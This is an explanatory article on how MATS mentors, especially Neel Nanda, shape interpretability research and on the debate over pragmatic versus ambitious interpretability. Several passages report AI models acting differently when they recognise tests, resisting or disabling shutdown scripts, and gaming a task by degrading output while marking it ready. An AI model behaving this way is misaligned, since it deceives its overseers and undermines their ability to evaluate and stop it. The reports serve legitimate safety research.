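# How mentors at frontier AI labs shape the direction of interpretability research

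## Interpretability, its training programmes and Google DeepMind's change of direction

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights (the numbers that make it up) and its activations (the numbers it produces as it runs). The field is young, and many people enter it through fellowships of a few months in which an experienced researcher supervises their first project. Some of the busiest supervisors work at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models. The clearest example is Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and has supervised about 60 people through a fellowship called MATS. In December 2025, he and his team announced that they had given up on completely reverse-engineering models and urged others to do the same.

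### Looking inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Training sets the weights, which fix how strongly each neuron responds to the ones before it. When the network handles an input, every neuron produces a number, its activation. Engineers can read all of these numbers, but they mostly can't tell why the network gives a particular answer, because nobody wrote down the procedure it follows. On the podcast AXRP in early 2023, Nanda compared working out that procedure to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs.

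To find out what one neuron does in an image-recognition network, a researcher can run thousands of pictures through the network and collect those that activate the neuron most. If they all show cars, she can hypothesise that the neuron detects cars, then test this by setting its activation to zero and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising them. Often, though, the pictures have nothing obvious in common. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

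For years the leading explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea known as superposition. Researchers turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate these concepts. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few components from a long list. Researchers hope that each component stands for one thing, so that cats and cars have separate components. The sum never matches the original activations exactly, and this difference is called approximation error.

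Ambitious interpretability aims at a near-complete reverse-engineering of a network. One hope behind it was that people could read a whole model and say for certain that it contained no deception. Nanda (2025) described this hope as narrow in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents still work in this direction. Cammarata now thinks that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. If he is right, ambitious work is much easier than most of the field came to believe.

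### MATS and the short route into the field

Few university groups specialise in interpretability, and a doctorate in one of them takes years, so short programmes offer a quicker way in. MATS, a nonprofit based in Berkeley and London, runs a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with senior mentors. MATS (2026) says it aims to solve "the talent pipeline bottleneck" in AI safety, and by mid-2026 it counted 527 alumni. The fellowship accepts technical people who have never worked in machine learning.

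MATS is organised into streams, each with one or more mentors, a research agenda and a set of fellows (called scholars in older documents). Applicants first choose among seven broad tracks, such as Empirical or Policy and Governance. Those who do well in the early tests then apply to particular streams. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set them a work test, and rank the ones they want. Applicants rank the streams, and MATS matches the two sets of rankings. MATS's *Summer 2026* compares this to applying to PhD supervisors, which is about right, although the main programme lasts ten to twelve weeks.

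During those weeks a fellow works full time on a research project and meets the mentor for at least an hour a week, with more contact over chat. A research manager on the MATS staff also meets most fellows weekly. How fellows get their projects depends on the stream. The mentors of a 2026 stream on cyber-defence benchmarks assigned the direction and left the tactics to the fellows. A stream on AI control, the study of how to keep untrusted models from doing damage, offered several projects and took suggestions. In the largest stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects in an opening session, and fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Most of these arrangements leave room for a fellow's own ideas, but the options come mostly from the mentors.

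MATS now runs three cohorts a year. The summer 2026 cohort, its largest up to then, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received one. For the summer of 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing. It reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

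The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) lists other funded programmes, like MATS, for people outside the usual academic and company hiring routes. Most require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning, and labs run some of them. Anthropic (2026) is recruiting established scientists and engineers for a residency of six weeks to six months, in which each works with an Anthropic mentor on problems outlined by the company's researchers. Anthropic notes that many of the field's senior people started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers.

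That background is a large part of why short programmes matter. A physicist who joins one may have read some interpretability papers but never done interpretability research. The mentor's project is then her first in the field, and quite possibly the one she shows to her next employer. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a December 2026 analysis of projects at MATS and three other programmes, Garg treats fellowship projects as bets on what the next group of researchers should learn to do. Fellows have less time than doctoral students to move away from a supervisor's first suggestion, since a doctorate takes years and a fellowship lasts a summer, perhaps followed by an extension with the same mentor.

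### Neel Nanda

Nanda studied at Cambridge, did several research internships and then joined Anthropic. There he worked with Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, on reverse-engineering the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. That work led to the discovery of induction heads, small circuits that look back for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. The researchers first found the circuit in a model with only two layers, then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Finding a mechanism from a toy model in much larger ones was very encouraging for anyone with ambitious hopes for interpretability.

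After Anthropic he worked independently, doing research and producing teaching material to help build the field. He joined DeepMind around early 2023. On AXRP then, he described the core of the field as taking a single finished model and understanding it, even if that took a great deal of time and effort. He already cared more about checking whether a particular system was safe than about a general science of deep learning. But he thought it could be "a mistake to be too goal-directed" in basic science, and he expected much of the work to prove useful in ways nobody could predict.

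Nanda later changed his mind about much of this. According to his MATS mentor page, *Neel Nanda*, he has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability and more optimistic about pragmatic approaches since mid-2024. He does less basic science and more "model biology", the study of how particular models come to behave as they do, as well as more applied work, such as monitoring models for harmful behaviour. His views had therefore changed well over a year before the public announcement, and before people joined his stream in 2025 through the online trial he uses to choose whom to supervise.

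### What the team announced in December 2025

Nanda and seven colleagues announced the change on 1 December 2025 in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Until the preceding year, they had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, in the hope that deep general understanding would eventually help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. Over that year they had moved to working directly on the problems that stand in the way of AGI going well, picking those that suit interpretability researchers' skills. They said they changed course because they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work and because far more capable models had made it possible to study new questions experimentally.

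They named the new approach pragmatic interpretability, meaning work that targets specific safety problems, is checked on measurable tasks and uses any method that works. Their leading example came from Anthropic, where the rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests fell to 0% with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. An Anthropic team under Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on two prompts, one describing a test and the other describing real use. The difference between them is a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds roughly to "this is a test". When the researchers subtracted this vector while the model ran, misbehaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases.

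Google DeepMind calls a distant goal a North Star. One example is stopping future models from acting differently when they are being tested. Researchers cannot experiment on models that do not exist yet, so they use a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the safety goal. In this case, the proxy task is suppressing the behaviour in Sonnet 4.5, which researchers can attempt and score now.

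The authors suggested that a researcher choosing a proxy task ask whether success at it would convince her that she had moved closer to the North Star. They also warned against optimizing too hard for the proxy. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score very well on a careless benchmark but miss strategic deception. Proxy tasks can also be broader than an engineering score. In one study they cite, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

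The rule for choosing tools was to start with the simplest, a policy the team calls method minimalism. Prompting, steering and reading a model's written reasoning come first, along with probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a chosen concept in the activations. More elaborate methods have to wait until these fail. The team had applied the rule to an experiment in which a model worked through maths problems under a warning that it would be shut down before the end. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The team read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and saw that the model was confused by two instructions it could not satisfy together. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time, and they stopped there without looking at a single activation. (Palisade,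 another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the clearer instruction.)

The researchers said their proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability. They defined the field by two conditions: the work uses a model's internals, and its purpose is to understand or explain behaviour. Their earlier research met both, but they now accept work that meets either one, which brings in three of the four cells below.

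| | To understand or explain behaviour | For some other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the model's internals** | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Steering a model, or monitoring it with probes |
| **Uses only inputs and outputs** | Reading a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted | Most ordinary machine learning (outside the new scope) |

Researchers may still follow their curiosity in a promising setting, but they should set a time limit in advance (the team aims for two weeks) and then look for a proxy task that confirms the finding. If they find none, the team usually advises trying something else. For people early in their careers, it often recommends a stricter version, with a tentative proxy task from the start. Several of the team's worked examples are MATS projects that its members supervised. In one, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang took training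 data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and looked for a way to stop a model from learning the cue without altering the data.

The post also called on more researchers who share its goals, in industry and in universities, to take the pragmatic approach. It advised readers who were persuaded to begin their next project by naming a North Star and a proxy task, and to spend a few days on simple methods before trying complicated ones. It described ambitious work as one bet among several and did not ask for it to stop. Its advice was for the marginal researcher, meaning the next person to decide what to work on, a description that fits newcomers choosing a first project especially well.

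A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it had turned substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while keeping some basic science. Lindsey's habits differ from Nanda's in one way relevant to training. DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way.

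Two of the best-known interpretability teams have therefore moved in the same general direction, and people at both labs mentor newcomers. A change of priorities at one lab, passed on through mentorship, could lead to narrowing, a fall in the variety of questions and methods that new researchers take up. Nobody has yet measured whether this has happened. Even if it has, it could be harmless if the work newcomers leave behind was not worth their time.

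## How one mentorship stream passes on research priorities

A mentor can pass on his priorities by selecting newcomers who already share them, assigning topics that follow from them, teaching his own judgement about what makes good research, and rewarding the work he likes with publications and recommendations. It matters which of these methods has the most influence, because a mentor who changes his mind can quickly revise a list of topics, but past fellows keep the judgement he taught them. Nanda's stream at MATS uses all four methods, and outsiders can follow most of the process because he publishes long instructions for applicants.

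### What applicants read first

Prospective applicants start with Nanda's description of the research he wants. In MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page of mentor profiles from around 2024, he still described the field as reverse-engineering and especially valued "deep and rigorous understanding", even where that meant answering very narrow questions. He argued that researchers have to look inside models because a helpful model and one that only pretends to be helpful may behave alike.

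The current description follows the pragmatic approach. According to his MATS page, a project may study a model's internals in depth or just read and edit its written reasoning, "whatever is the right tool for the job". This includes projects that only read transcripts, which the 2024 description would have excluded.

Applicants also get a list of suggested problems, and the early 2025 list was written while the stream's priorities were changing. Nanda (2025), in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, wrote that in earlier rounds he had been "predominantly interested in Sparse Autoencoder projects". He now thought SAEs "unlikely to be a silver bullet" and expected to vary his projects more. He listed reasoning models first, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. He suggested keeping the first few lines of a model's reasoning, having it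 write the rest again, and checking whether it reached the same answer. Another heading was model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training to find what changed. Under "Being useful", he asked for tasks that could be defined without mentioning interpretability, with a fair comparison against methods that don't use it.

SAEs still had a long entry, but much of it consisted of doubts about whether they find the right concepts and whether researchers describe the components too broadly. Nanda also invited work on the field's assumptions, including whether superposition and circuits are real, so someone with ambitious tastes could have found a problem on the list. But it was still one person's list, and a newcomer with a few days to spare has good reason to pick from it. One reader commented that almost anyone could start on such questions, and that working on them under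 Nanda was "likely to lead to a high quality paper".

In August 2025, Nanda told applicants that he was open to any application showing strong research skill, but would be more excited by those that matched his interests. He also said he loved being surprised by something new. He had been more explicit on the 2024 page, which listed "shared research taste" as a criterion. He called it fuzzy and said he wanted fellows "excited about the same kinds of research questions that I am excited about". He advised applicants not to try to optimise for it and said he mentioned it only to be transparent. This is selection for agreement, though the criterion came at the end of a long list of skills.

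Lee Sharkey, then at the safety organisation Apollo Research, had a profile on the same page and asked every applicant for a project proposal. He predicted that, on balance, proposing an original project instead of choosing one of his would not affect an applicant's chances. He was most excited by people who could set their own direction, but he expected most applicants to be worse than he was at coming up with directions that interested him. Something similar is probably true of any mentor who invites original ideas and then judges them.

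### The research task

In a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, Nanda explained that he relies heavily on a work task to select applicants and does not interview them. This replaces the usual MATS process of tests and interviews. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with up to two more hours for a summary. Background reading does not count towards the limit. They may submit research they have already done, but he holds it to a higher standard.

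He looks for clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism, pragmatism and good taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. Taste leaves the most room for a mentor's own preferences, since people disagree about which problems are interesting. Most of the other qualities would be just as useful to an ambitious researcher.

About 32 applicants get through. Many have never had a research programme, so Nanda can hardly choose most of them for their loyalty to one. Five of the eight fellows he took in the summer of 2025 had little earlier experience of mechanistic interpretability. His four most recent cohorts at that point included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders, alongside nine current or recent PhD students in machine learning. For people like the traders, the application may be their first interpretability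 research. Some unsuccessful applicants have told Nanda that they enjoyed it enough to pursue a research career.

Outside data don't settle how strongly he selects for agreement. *MATS fellow selection* statistically analyses MATS applications across several cohorts, but its comparisons between streams exclude his because he runs a separate process.

The timing of the Summer 2026 round gave applicants an unusually clear view of what Nanda wanted. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), published on 24 November 2025, gave a deadline of 23 December. Google DeepMind's post on pragmatic interpretability came out on 1 December, so anyone still working on an application had three weeks to read its advice about North Stars and proxy tasks. Nanda wrote that advice and would also judge the applications.

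### The exploration phase and the sprint

The exploration phase takes place online, lasts five weeks and pays a stipend. For the first three weeks, participants work part time. They read, go to talks and work together on projects that last a few days, and Nanda lets them decide how to divide their time. The last two weeks are a full-time research sprint in pairs. Performance in the sprint largely determines who gets the eight or so places in the research phase.

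The stream used to be less competitive. MATS (2023) described two weeks of learning and a two-week sprint, after which nine of 19 participants advanced. Now about one in four does. Participants know that Nanda will judge the sprint, so tougher competition gives them more reason to choose a problem he is likely to care about, whether or not he wants them to think that way.

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, who entered the winter 2026 cohort, spent their sprint on test environments for studying misbehaviour in models. They later dropped those environments but kept the subject. In March 2026, after two months in the research phase, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, examined why a model acted as it did. In a case like this, it is hard to tell whether the mentor selected people for their work on a subject or assigned it to them,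 because the pair did well on a subject Nanda already favoured and then kept working on it with his help.

Kroiz also worked on a project with Greg Kocher during the exploration phase. They found evidence that a model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and that steering still works in such cases. Their adviser was Tim Hua, who had written a paper with Nanda and others on steering test-aware models to behave as if they were in real use. Newcomers can therefore pick up a topic from a slightly more experienced researcher without Nanda assigning it.

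The two dozen or so people who do not advance also keep some connection to the stream. In the summer 2025 round, five of them found other MATS mentors through taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now works under Nanda at Google DeepMind, says in his MATS profile, *Arthur Conmy*, that he will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with. Conmy prefers fellows who want to make interpretability useful for safety, so some of those who miss a place with Nanda may end up with a mentor whose priorities are close to Nanda's.

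### Supervision and its rewards

The research phase lasts 12 weeks, in person. Fellows work in pairs, and each pair meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week, with some messages in between. Each pair gets 18 hours of meetings in total, slightly less than the maximum an applicant may spend on the entry task. Four pairs take up six hours of his week, which helps explain how he can supervise so many people while running a team at a large company.

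Nanda thinks so little time can be enough because a supervisor can supply research taste while fellows develop their own. He uses the term for the conceptual skills that research needs alongside practical ones, such as writing code and running experiments. Taste takes a long time to develop because researchers get poor feedback on their judgements, but it takes very little time to use. Nanda helps fellows choose problems, recognise dead ends and design experiments that rule out other explanations, and he points them to papers they have missed. Past fellows have told him that he is good at finding flaws and generating ideas, and that he expects independence and can be fairly blunt.

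Much of what a fellow learns from a mentor, such as looking for alternative explanations, would help anyone in the field. But choosing a problem and deciding when to drop it determine what a fellow works on. If she relies on her mentor's judgement for those decisions, she also takes on some of his priorities, even if he never assigns her anything.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), a paper from the summer 2026 cohort, shows how the work is divided. The project aimed to improve a kind of language model that reads another model's activations and answers questions about them in plain English. The two lead fellows ran all the experiments and did all the writing. Niclas Luick contributed one of the main ideas, Adam Karvonen provided mentorship and guidance, and Nanda provided what the paper calls senior mentorship.

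Bauer and colleagues took much of their agenda from two posts that Nanda had written with other junior researchers in March 2026. In one, Arya Jakkli and colleagues complained that activation oracles were hard to use because they made things up and gave vague answers. Jakkli had been a fellow that winter, and MATS (2026) lists a talk by him on bringing out hidden behaviours in language models. The other post, by Daria Ivanova, Riya Tyagi and colleagues, provided a set of hard test tasks. Bauer and colleagues rebuilt the training data, fed in activations from several layers and made some smaller changes. Together, these changes raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance.

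Bauer's group also corrected the earlier work. Jakkli's group had reported that oracles did little better than chance at detecting sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Bauer's group traced this largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "no" whatever the question. Its answers were right 50% of the time, but how strongly it leaned towards "yes" separated the cases well, with a score of 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The topic came from within the stream, but the fellows were free to disagree with their predecessors' findings. Bauer's group also reported that oracles given extra training on Ivanova's tasks never beat a simple linear probe. Nanda asks for this sort of comparison in his instructions to applicants.

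The research phase is meant to end in a paper. Nanda says the typical fellow publishes at least one as co-first author at a top machine learning conference, though he ranks doing good research above publishing it. For an undergraduate or a former software engineer, such a paper is a valuable credential. Conference reviewers decide whether to accept it, and they have no particular reason to share Nanda's priorities. He influences their decision mainly by helping to choose and improve the project.

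Nanda has more direct control over recommendations. In 2023, MATS chose fellows for its extension largely based on a mentor's endorsement and outside funding. His fellows often stay on for three to twelve months to finish their paper, and some publish a second. Counting the exploration phase, a fellow who takes the longest extension spends well over a year in the stream.

### How the topics changed

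One of the first projects Nanda supervised, in 2022, belonged entirely to the ambitious tradition. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda trained small networks on group operations, such as combining two rotations of a triangle into one. They reverse-engineered the algorithm the networks had learned and asked whether different networks always learn the same one, a question known as universality. The evidence was mixed. All the networks used solutions from one family, but which of those solutions each network used was arbitrary.

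Much of the work then turned to SAEs. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, a list of 46 publications, includes nine different papers from 2024 and 2025 with "sparse autoencoders" in the title, and none from 2023 or 2026. The list is a rough guide, because it mixes MATS projects with Nanda's other research and has only five papers for 2026. In one MATS project, Javier Ferrando, Oscar Balcells Obeso and colleagues used SAEs to find components that indicate whether a model recognises the person or film in a question. They showed that these components affect whether the model admits ignorance or invents an answer.

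By 2025 several fellows were studying what further training does to a model. Casademunt and Juang, for example, worked on misleading cues in training data. Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops and tries another approach. They found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no reasoning training. When they added it to the activations of a reasoning model built from Llama, that model backtracked more. The reasoning training had apparently reused a direction already present in the original model.

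Nanda's list from early 2025 contains both halves of that idea, since it suggests steering a model to make it backtrack and comparing reasoning models with their originals. Nanda also passes on to one cohort some of what he learned from the one before. The same list recommends a type of SAE that his fellow Bart Bussmann helped invent, model-diffing tools that Connor Kissane, Clément Dumas and Julian Minder had trained, and an inexpensive way of breaking a model's safety training that Andy Arditi had found.

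The 2026 projects are mostly about why models behave as they do. In one post from the winter cohort, Singh and Kroiz imagine that a lab has caught its coding agent putting a bug in important code and needs to know why. The author page of Rajamanoharan, who supervises fellows with Nanda, lists another project, which examines how well training can give a model complex values. Anthropic's long constitution for its Claude models prompted that question.

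*Why do models task game*, a summer 2026 post that Nanda co-wrote, illustrates the style. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked, and to leave the work as a draft if it failed. A local script checked both speed and appearance, but the automatic checks before release covered neither. In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the speed target by spoiling the charts, noted in its reasoning that the automatic checks would miss this, and marked the work as ready anyway. The researchers could see this behavior without examining the model's activations.

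Basic science continues alongside this. In July 2026, *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, a MATS-supported post that also appears on Nanda's author page, used the J-lens, an Anthropic technique that translates activations into words the model is disposed to say. It followed up a finding, first reported in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, that the word "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appeared in the model's middle layers when it had to find the lowest common multiple of two numbers. One way to find that multiple is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, that is 2,430 divided by 9, or 270. Replacing the model's internal value of 9 with 3 could make it answer 810, which is 2,430 divided by 3. This is reverse-engineering much as Nanda described it in 2024, on a model with 27 billion parameters. Nanda has since co-written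 a benchmark of 3,356 questions for tools that turn activations into text, which gives this kind of work a measurable task too.

### What outlasts a change of mind

Nanda's change of mind in mid-2024 partly tests which channels keep working after a mentor changes direction. Topics changed fastest. He had a new list within a year, although papers on SAEs kept coming out through 2025, partly because conferences publish work months after it is finished. Selection for shared interests could change just as quickly, since he revises his instructions between rounds. Selection for skill hardly changed. He asked for truth-seeking, practicality and scepticism in 2024, and for truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism in 2025.

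The effects of teaching last much longer. Someone who joined the stream in 2023 learned from Nanda when he valued deep answers to narrow questions, and he cannot take that lesson back. She may have followed his later writing and changed her mind too, but her papers stay on her CV either way, and a recommendation that has already got her a job cannot be undone. Nanda can apply new priorities only to future recommendations. If he decided next year that ambitious interpretability was promising after all, new fellows would probably get different problems within a cohort or two, but the 60 or so people he has already supervised would keep their current skills and specialisms.

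Later work also reuses technical methods. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, introduced a quick and relatively accurate way to find which parts of a network cause a behaviour, a standard task in reverse-engineering. A year later, *R-lens*, another post on his author page, used the same technique to make the J-lens clearer in a model's early layers. In one test, the researchers asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated. The original J-lens first showed "Japan" at layer 14, and the new version at layer 2.

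### People he never meets

Many people learn from Nanda without applying to his stream. He wrote tutorials and reading lists, and he built TransformerLens, a software library for reading and altering the activations inside language models. Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda* describes the library as widely used. A library like this makes certain experiments easier, so people tend to run them whether or not Nanda still recommends them.

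Joseph Bloom, whose biography appears in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, was one of Nanda's fellows and used to maintain TransformerLens. He wrote SAE Lens, a similar package for sparse autoencoders, and has mentored researchers in another programme.

Since 2025 Nanda has also taught through language models. He strongly encourages applicants to use them and has compiled a file of about 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) for applicants to load. It contains tutorials, important papers, his own blog posts, and the documentation and source code for the main libraries. He recommended giving the whole file to Gemini 2.5 Pro by default, since that model could take in a million tokens at once. An applicant who then asks Gemini how to test an idea gets an answer that draws on material Nanda chose. He can replace the file at any time, which makes it easier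 to update than a library or a former fellow's training, but anyone who saved an old copy can keep using it.

His advice also reaches established researchers. In *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform*, Ferreira da Silva thanks him for suggesting an experiment that tested the J-lens with a new method for recognising meaningful directions in a model. The post on task gaming also prompted further work, as it included its test environments and some problems for others to solve. *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* took up one of these problems, whether models cheat because they are averse to the task. When the researchers gave a model more errors to fix, it gave up more often but did not cheat more.

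## The case that concentrated mentorship narrows the field

Nanda reaches many newcomers. To argue that this is a problem, a critic also has to show that the people he influences become too alike and that interpretability loses something valuable as a result. Several researchers have argued for parts of this case, most of them in December 2025 in response to the announcement of the pragmatic approach, but hardly anyone has put the parts together. Most of these critics weren't writing about mentorship, and some would reject one another's conclusions.

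### Giving up on deep understanding

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, commented under Google DeepMind's post that he distrusted the team's way of choosing problems. The team starts from a theory of change, an account of how the work would help AGI go well, and wants its work to be useful within about ten years. Ngo expected this kind of reasoning to steer people away from important discoveries, which he thought often come from open-ended curiosity. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

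The team had partly conceded this in an appendix. They wrote that undirected work might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some fraction of the field should keep doing it, though they disagreed among themselves about how much of it to do. But they thought that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that basic science without clear milestones feels like "fumbling in the dark".

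Ngo then discussed AI safety research in general. An older generation had hoped for fundamental progress in understanding intelligence, and those who have since lost that hope at least know what they abandoned. He feared that the next generation would give up on the same ideal "before they even know what they've given up on".

This remark bears most directly on mentoring. Nanda spent years reverse-engineering networks before he lost confidence in that approach. A fellow who starts with a North Star and a proxy task in her first week may never find out what that work is like, so she can't really judge whether he was right to leave it. Ngo didn't make this connection himself. He suspected that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had turned his own generation away from scientific ambition, an explanation that doesn't depend on mentors.

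Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that some people believe incremental work can greatly reduce the risk from AI. He thinks "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" happens that way. He named several lines of work that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring models' written reasoning and interpreting reasoning models. The same week, he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he expects to see problems coming and that researchers can already work on the underlying difficulties step by step.

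After this exchange, Ngo clarified that most of his comment, including the warning about the next generation, was not mainly about Nanda or pragmatic interpretability. He distinguished scientific work on alignment from engineering work, and both from work that mainly persuades politicians. He wanted more science, meaning research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people would know in advance had worked. He saw ambitious interpretability as an attempt at this. He thought pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering and could drift towards persuasion. For example, a method that stops models from acting differently when tested might help engineers fix a model, or it might mostly supply better evidence to show lab leaders.

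Shah answered that Ngo's "engineering" includes a great deal of what most people call science, much of it done in universities. They still disagreed about whether this work can be relied on. Shah thinks it substantially lowers the risk on average, while Ngo thinks it helps only if people get lucky and can also do harm. Someone who agrees with Shah has much less reason to mind if most newcomers choose pragmatic projects.

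### Deference to admired researchers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected from the opposite position. He thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly ("Most people pivot quietly") and said he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years. He blamed the community's "genius worship culture", naming Chris Olah as the person it worshipped. He wrote that the approach had stayed dominant for years even though anyone could have foreseen how it would turn out.

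In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott made a technical case against the field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of effort had produced no insight into how AI systems behave, and they blamed a mistaken founding assumption. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more interpretability research and said he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

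Hendrycks was therefore criticising the older, ambitious programme, and he presumably welcomes much of what Nanda now recommends. But his complaint about deference applies to any research direction. Nanda learned interpretability from Olah at Anthropic, and dozens of people have since learned it from Nanda. If researchers once followed Olah because they admired him, they could follow Nanda for the same reason, and the field would again find out late if he was wrong. Sparse autoencoders give some idea of how much effort could be wasted. Nanda's own team now thinks they were never useful enough to justify the work the field put into them.

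Hendrycks gave little evidence that deference was the cause, though. He inferred it from how long the approach stayed dominant, but researchers may have kept using it because they found the early results convincing. The discovery of induction heads, for example, was striking regardless of who made it. Another reader replied that a few people do have far more impact than everyone else, in which case it makes sense to pay them special attention.

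Ngo and Hendrycks could both want newcomers to rely less on a few senior people's judgement, but they would hope for very different results. Ngo counts mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seem reliably good to him, while Hendrycks thinks that the field should have foreseen its failure.

### What newcomers might stop doing

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious approach. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares it to using a debugger. A programmer without one prints out values here and there and slowly builds up a picture that may be wrong, whereas with a debugger she sees at once that she has been making false assumptions. Gao thinks this matters most where two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when it is unclear whether a model is scheming.

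Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. An engineer who fixes a program by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again. A safety method is more likely to keep working on new systems, or at least to show signs of trouble before it fails, if researchers understand why it works.

There has been progress too. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model handles one simple grammatical task. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and it left out other large parts of the network. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours Gao's group, because it trained new models to be easy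 to interpret while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao expects the techniques to extend to existing models.

The plan starts with very small models. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 and then larger models. Newcomers who follow Google DeepMind's advice are unlikely to begin with models that small. The team thinks toy models and tiny language models, including GPT-2 Small, are so far from frontier models that a researcher may end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It accepts that such projects can be great, but asks more of them, including a convincing North Star and proxy task. Nanda's early career gives some support to Gao's approach, since Nanda and his colleagues first found induction heads in a two-layer model.

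The other difficulty is how much time to allow. Google DeepMind suggests that a researcher who has found no proxy task by the end of her exploration period extend it at most once, again with a fixed limit. The team allows longer periods for areas with slow experiments, such as designing new architectures. One supporter of Gao's post proposed instead that an agenda is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

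Gao also describes an incentive that would discourage newcomers under any mentor. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers use weaker ones. Progress means finding explanations that pass slightly stricter tests, but the paper may look no more impressive than the last one. Gao wants the field to value this rigour more. A fellow with twelve weeks to produce a paper for her next job application has unusually little reason to adopt stricter tests before the field values them.

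The ambitious programme has a problem of its own, which another commenter put to Gao. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in her head, so full understanding looks impossible. If the goal is only to answer questions more reliably than pragmatic methods do, it is unclear what makes it ambitious. The commenter still wanted most of these agendas to continue, because they seem likely to produce new abilities and to survive a change in how AI works. Another reader was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying different approaches and hoped that people would "diversify and not converge". (Gao replied that the post was a personal opinion and didn't necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team.)

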